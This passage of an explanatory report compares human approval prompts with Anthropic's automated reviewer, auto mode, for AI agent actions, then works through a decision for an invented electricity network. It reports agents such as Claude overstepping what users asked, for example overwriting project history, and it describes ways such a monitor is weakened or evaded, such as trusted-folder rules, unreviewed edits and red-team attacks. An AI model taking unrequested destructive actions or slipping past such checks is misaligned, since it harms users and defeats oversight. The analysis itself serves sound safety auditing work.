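The second row is the cleanest test of narrowing. The model showed people all 7 unrequested actions, so these made up 70% of the prompts instead of 39%, yet people blocked no more of them. The lower rate in the third row is harder to interpret because Yan recruited some of that group later, without random assignment.

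The experiment took about 11 minutes, too short for anyone to get used to the prompts the way an engineer does over months. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless or welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. The results therefore show only that fewer prompts don't automatically improve the decisions of someone new to them, not that narrowing the check fails in a control room.

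People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came back to them. Reviewers who choose which requests they see may ask for nearly all of them and still approve most, so it is better for the organization to decide which actions need approval.

In their survey, Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom. More than half of the responses mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it does, or a way to undo it. This suggests that an action meeting all three conditions is a good candidate for dropping approval. Connecting a line where people may be working does not meet the last condition, because an injury cannot be undone.

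### Replacing routine review

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer, auto mode, on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that it showed to paid testers. The company published enough figures to work out how often people and software agreed:

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

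Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have blocked 943 of the more than one thousand commands, or 89.6%, which is only 6 more than auto mode blocked alone.

The value of a second reviewer depends on how many of the first one's misses she catches. If the automated reviewer catches a share *a* of dangerous items, and the person catches a share *h* of those it misses, then:

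combined catch rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

The testers caught 6 of auto mode's 116 misses, so *h* was about 5%. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, which suggests that the commands it missed were harder for people too. An organization that estimates the benefit of a second reviewer from her overall catch rate will therefore probably overestimate it.

An attentive expert could still make a large difference. If she caught half of the commands that auto mode missed, the combined catch rate would be 94.5%, and if she caught 90% of them, it would be 98.9%. The testers' results are good evidence against relying on people who click through prompts, but they don't show what an experienced engineer with ten minutes and a clear screen would catch.

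The result may not apply to unfamiliar failures either. The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, while real mistakes can look like reasonable attempts to help. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Employees had stopped some of these actions, and others were discovered only afterwards.

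In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might take a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user has an advantage over any outside reviewer because she knows what she meant. Paid testers working through somebody else's task wouldn't have had that advantage.

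Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The AI took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, serious enough to damage a live system, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. Another AI model graded the harm, so its mistakes could also have affected the comparison.

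Even if a program has a high catch rate, a named person has to answer for the decision to use it and for its limits, because nobody can discipline a program or question it at an inquiry. That person should have the power to change the system. An engineer who presses an approval button without time to read what she is approving isn't meaningfully accountable. Laws may also limit what an organization can automate. In the EU, once the AI Act's duties apply, the network would need to ensure that people could still understand, override and stop the agent.

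In March, Anthropic called its auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, even after the comparison with paid testers, it advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

### Auditing the automated reviewer

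An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and auto mode's catch rate stayed the same however long a session lasted. But people can weaken an automated reviewer by changing its rules, the exceptions to them or the systems around it.

Anthropic ships auto mode with more than twenty rules for what to block and a short list of exceptions. Users can edit both and list the services they trust. Suppose a company lists a storage folder as internal and later gives a supplier access to it. Auto mode may still treat uploads to that folder as safe, even though the data now leaves the company. Testing the reviewer only after software updates would miss this problem, because the reviewer itself hasn't changed.

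Some actions never reach the reviewer. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the current project without a check, on the reasoning that people can review those edits later. If a team stops doing so, the edits get no review at all. An update can also change whether a person or software does the checking. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions from a particular version of Claude Code onward. An auditor should therefore record the version and mode on each machine, as well as the rules.

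Improving a check can also introduce new misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the system, Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Retesting only the earlier misses wouldn't have revealed the new ones.

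Software is much easier to test than a person. An auditor can give it 1,000 planted errors in an afternoon, while testing an engineer on that many, at two a day, would take well over a year. The auditor should keep some of the errors secret from the people who adjust the system, run the full set after every change, and regularly add new kinds of mistake. The auditor should also repeat difficult items, because the software can give different answers to the same item. When Yan had a language model label the same tools ten times by what they could do, five of the ten difficult tools got inconsistent labels.

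The audit should also cover what happens when automated review stops. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The person who takes over may have approved nothing for hours, and now faces a situation the software couldn't resolve. Bainbridge described the same problem in automated plants.

### The decision for the electricity network

Suppose attempts to repair the human check have failed in the invented network, and the engineers still go back to catching fewer dangerous requests a month after each quarterly audit. They catch 63% on average and miss about 27 a year.

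The auditor first checks whether the engineers can still do the job. They catch 28 of 30 planted errors when they have two minutes per request and no phone calls. They still have the skill, but they don't keep reading carefully through 200 requests a day.

He then looks for a way to narrow the check. Only 5% of requests, or ten a day, involve a line near a crew, but these include 80% of the dangerous ones. With 100 minutes a day for reading, the engineers would have ten minutes for each. If they caught 90% of the dangerous requests in this short queue, the catch rate for the whole network would be:

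share of dangerous requests still reviewed × catch rate on those = 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

This is better than 63%, but nobody would look at the other 15 or so dangerous requests a year.

Next, the network tries an automated reviewer for three months without acting on its answers. The reviewer would have stopped 255 of 300 planted errors, or 85%, and refused about one harmless request a day. Of the 45 errors it misses, 36 involve a crew. The auditor plants these 36 in a trial version of the short queue, and the engineers catch 18.

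The table shows how many dangerous requests would get through each year under each option, assuming that real errors resemble the planted ones. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Option | Near a crew | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the repairs as before | 21 | 5 | 27 |
| Engineers review only requests near a crew | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Automated reviewer checks everything alone | 9 | 2 | 11 |
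| Automated reviewer checks everything, and engineers also review requests near a crew | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| A repair that lasts all year | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The network chooses the combination. A lasting repair would do about as well overall, but the engineers' record gives little reason to expect one. The automated reviewer alone would let through fewer dangerous requests overall than the engineers' short queue, but more of those near a crew, where a mistake can kill someone. The estimate that the combination would let through 4 dangerous requests near a crew is uncertain because it rests on only 36 planted errors. The engineers could catch anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of what the automated reviewer misses, so the true number could be between 3 and 6.

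The engineer decides on each request near a crew without seeing the automated reviewer's answer, and the action goes ahead only if both approve. About one in 60 requests in her queue is then dangerous, up from one in 1,000, and she is less likely to miss dangerous requests when they are less rare. If she saw only the requests the reviewer had approved, about one in 400 would be dangerous, and she might also assume the reviewer's approval meant they were safe.

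When the automated reviewer refuses a request elsewhere on the network, an engineer can overrule it by giving a reason. If the reviewer stops working, the agent waits, because the engineers can't suddenly return to reading 200 requests a day. The head of network operations is accountable for the reviewer. The auditor tests it every quarter and after any change to its model, its rules or the crew list it reads. The auditor also continues to plant errors in the engineers' queue.

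The managers still have to decide whether about 4 dangerous actions near a crew each year are acceptable. If not, they can stop the agent from switching those lines and have engineers plan the ten operations a day themselves. Engineers make switching mistakes too, so the managers should first measure how many and have a second engineer check each plan. But planning these operations would give the engineers regular practice at the skill they need to judge the agent's other requests.
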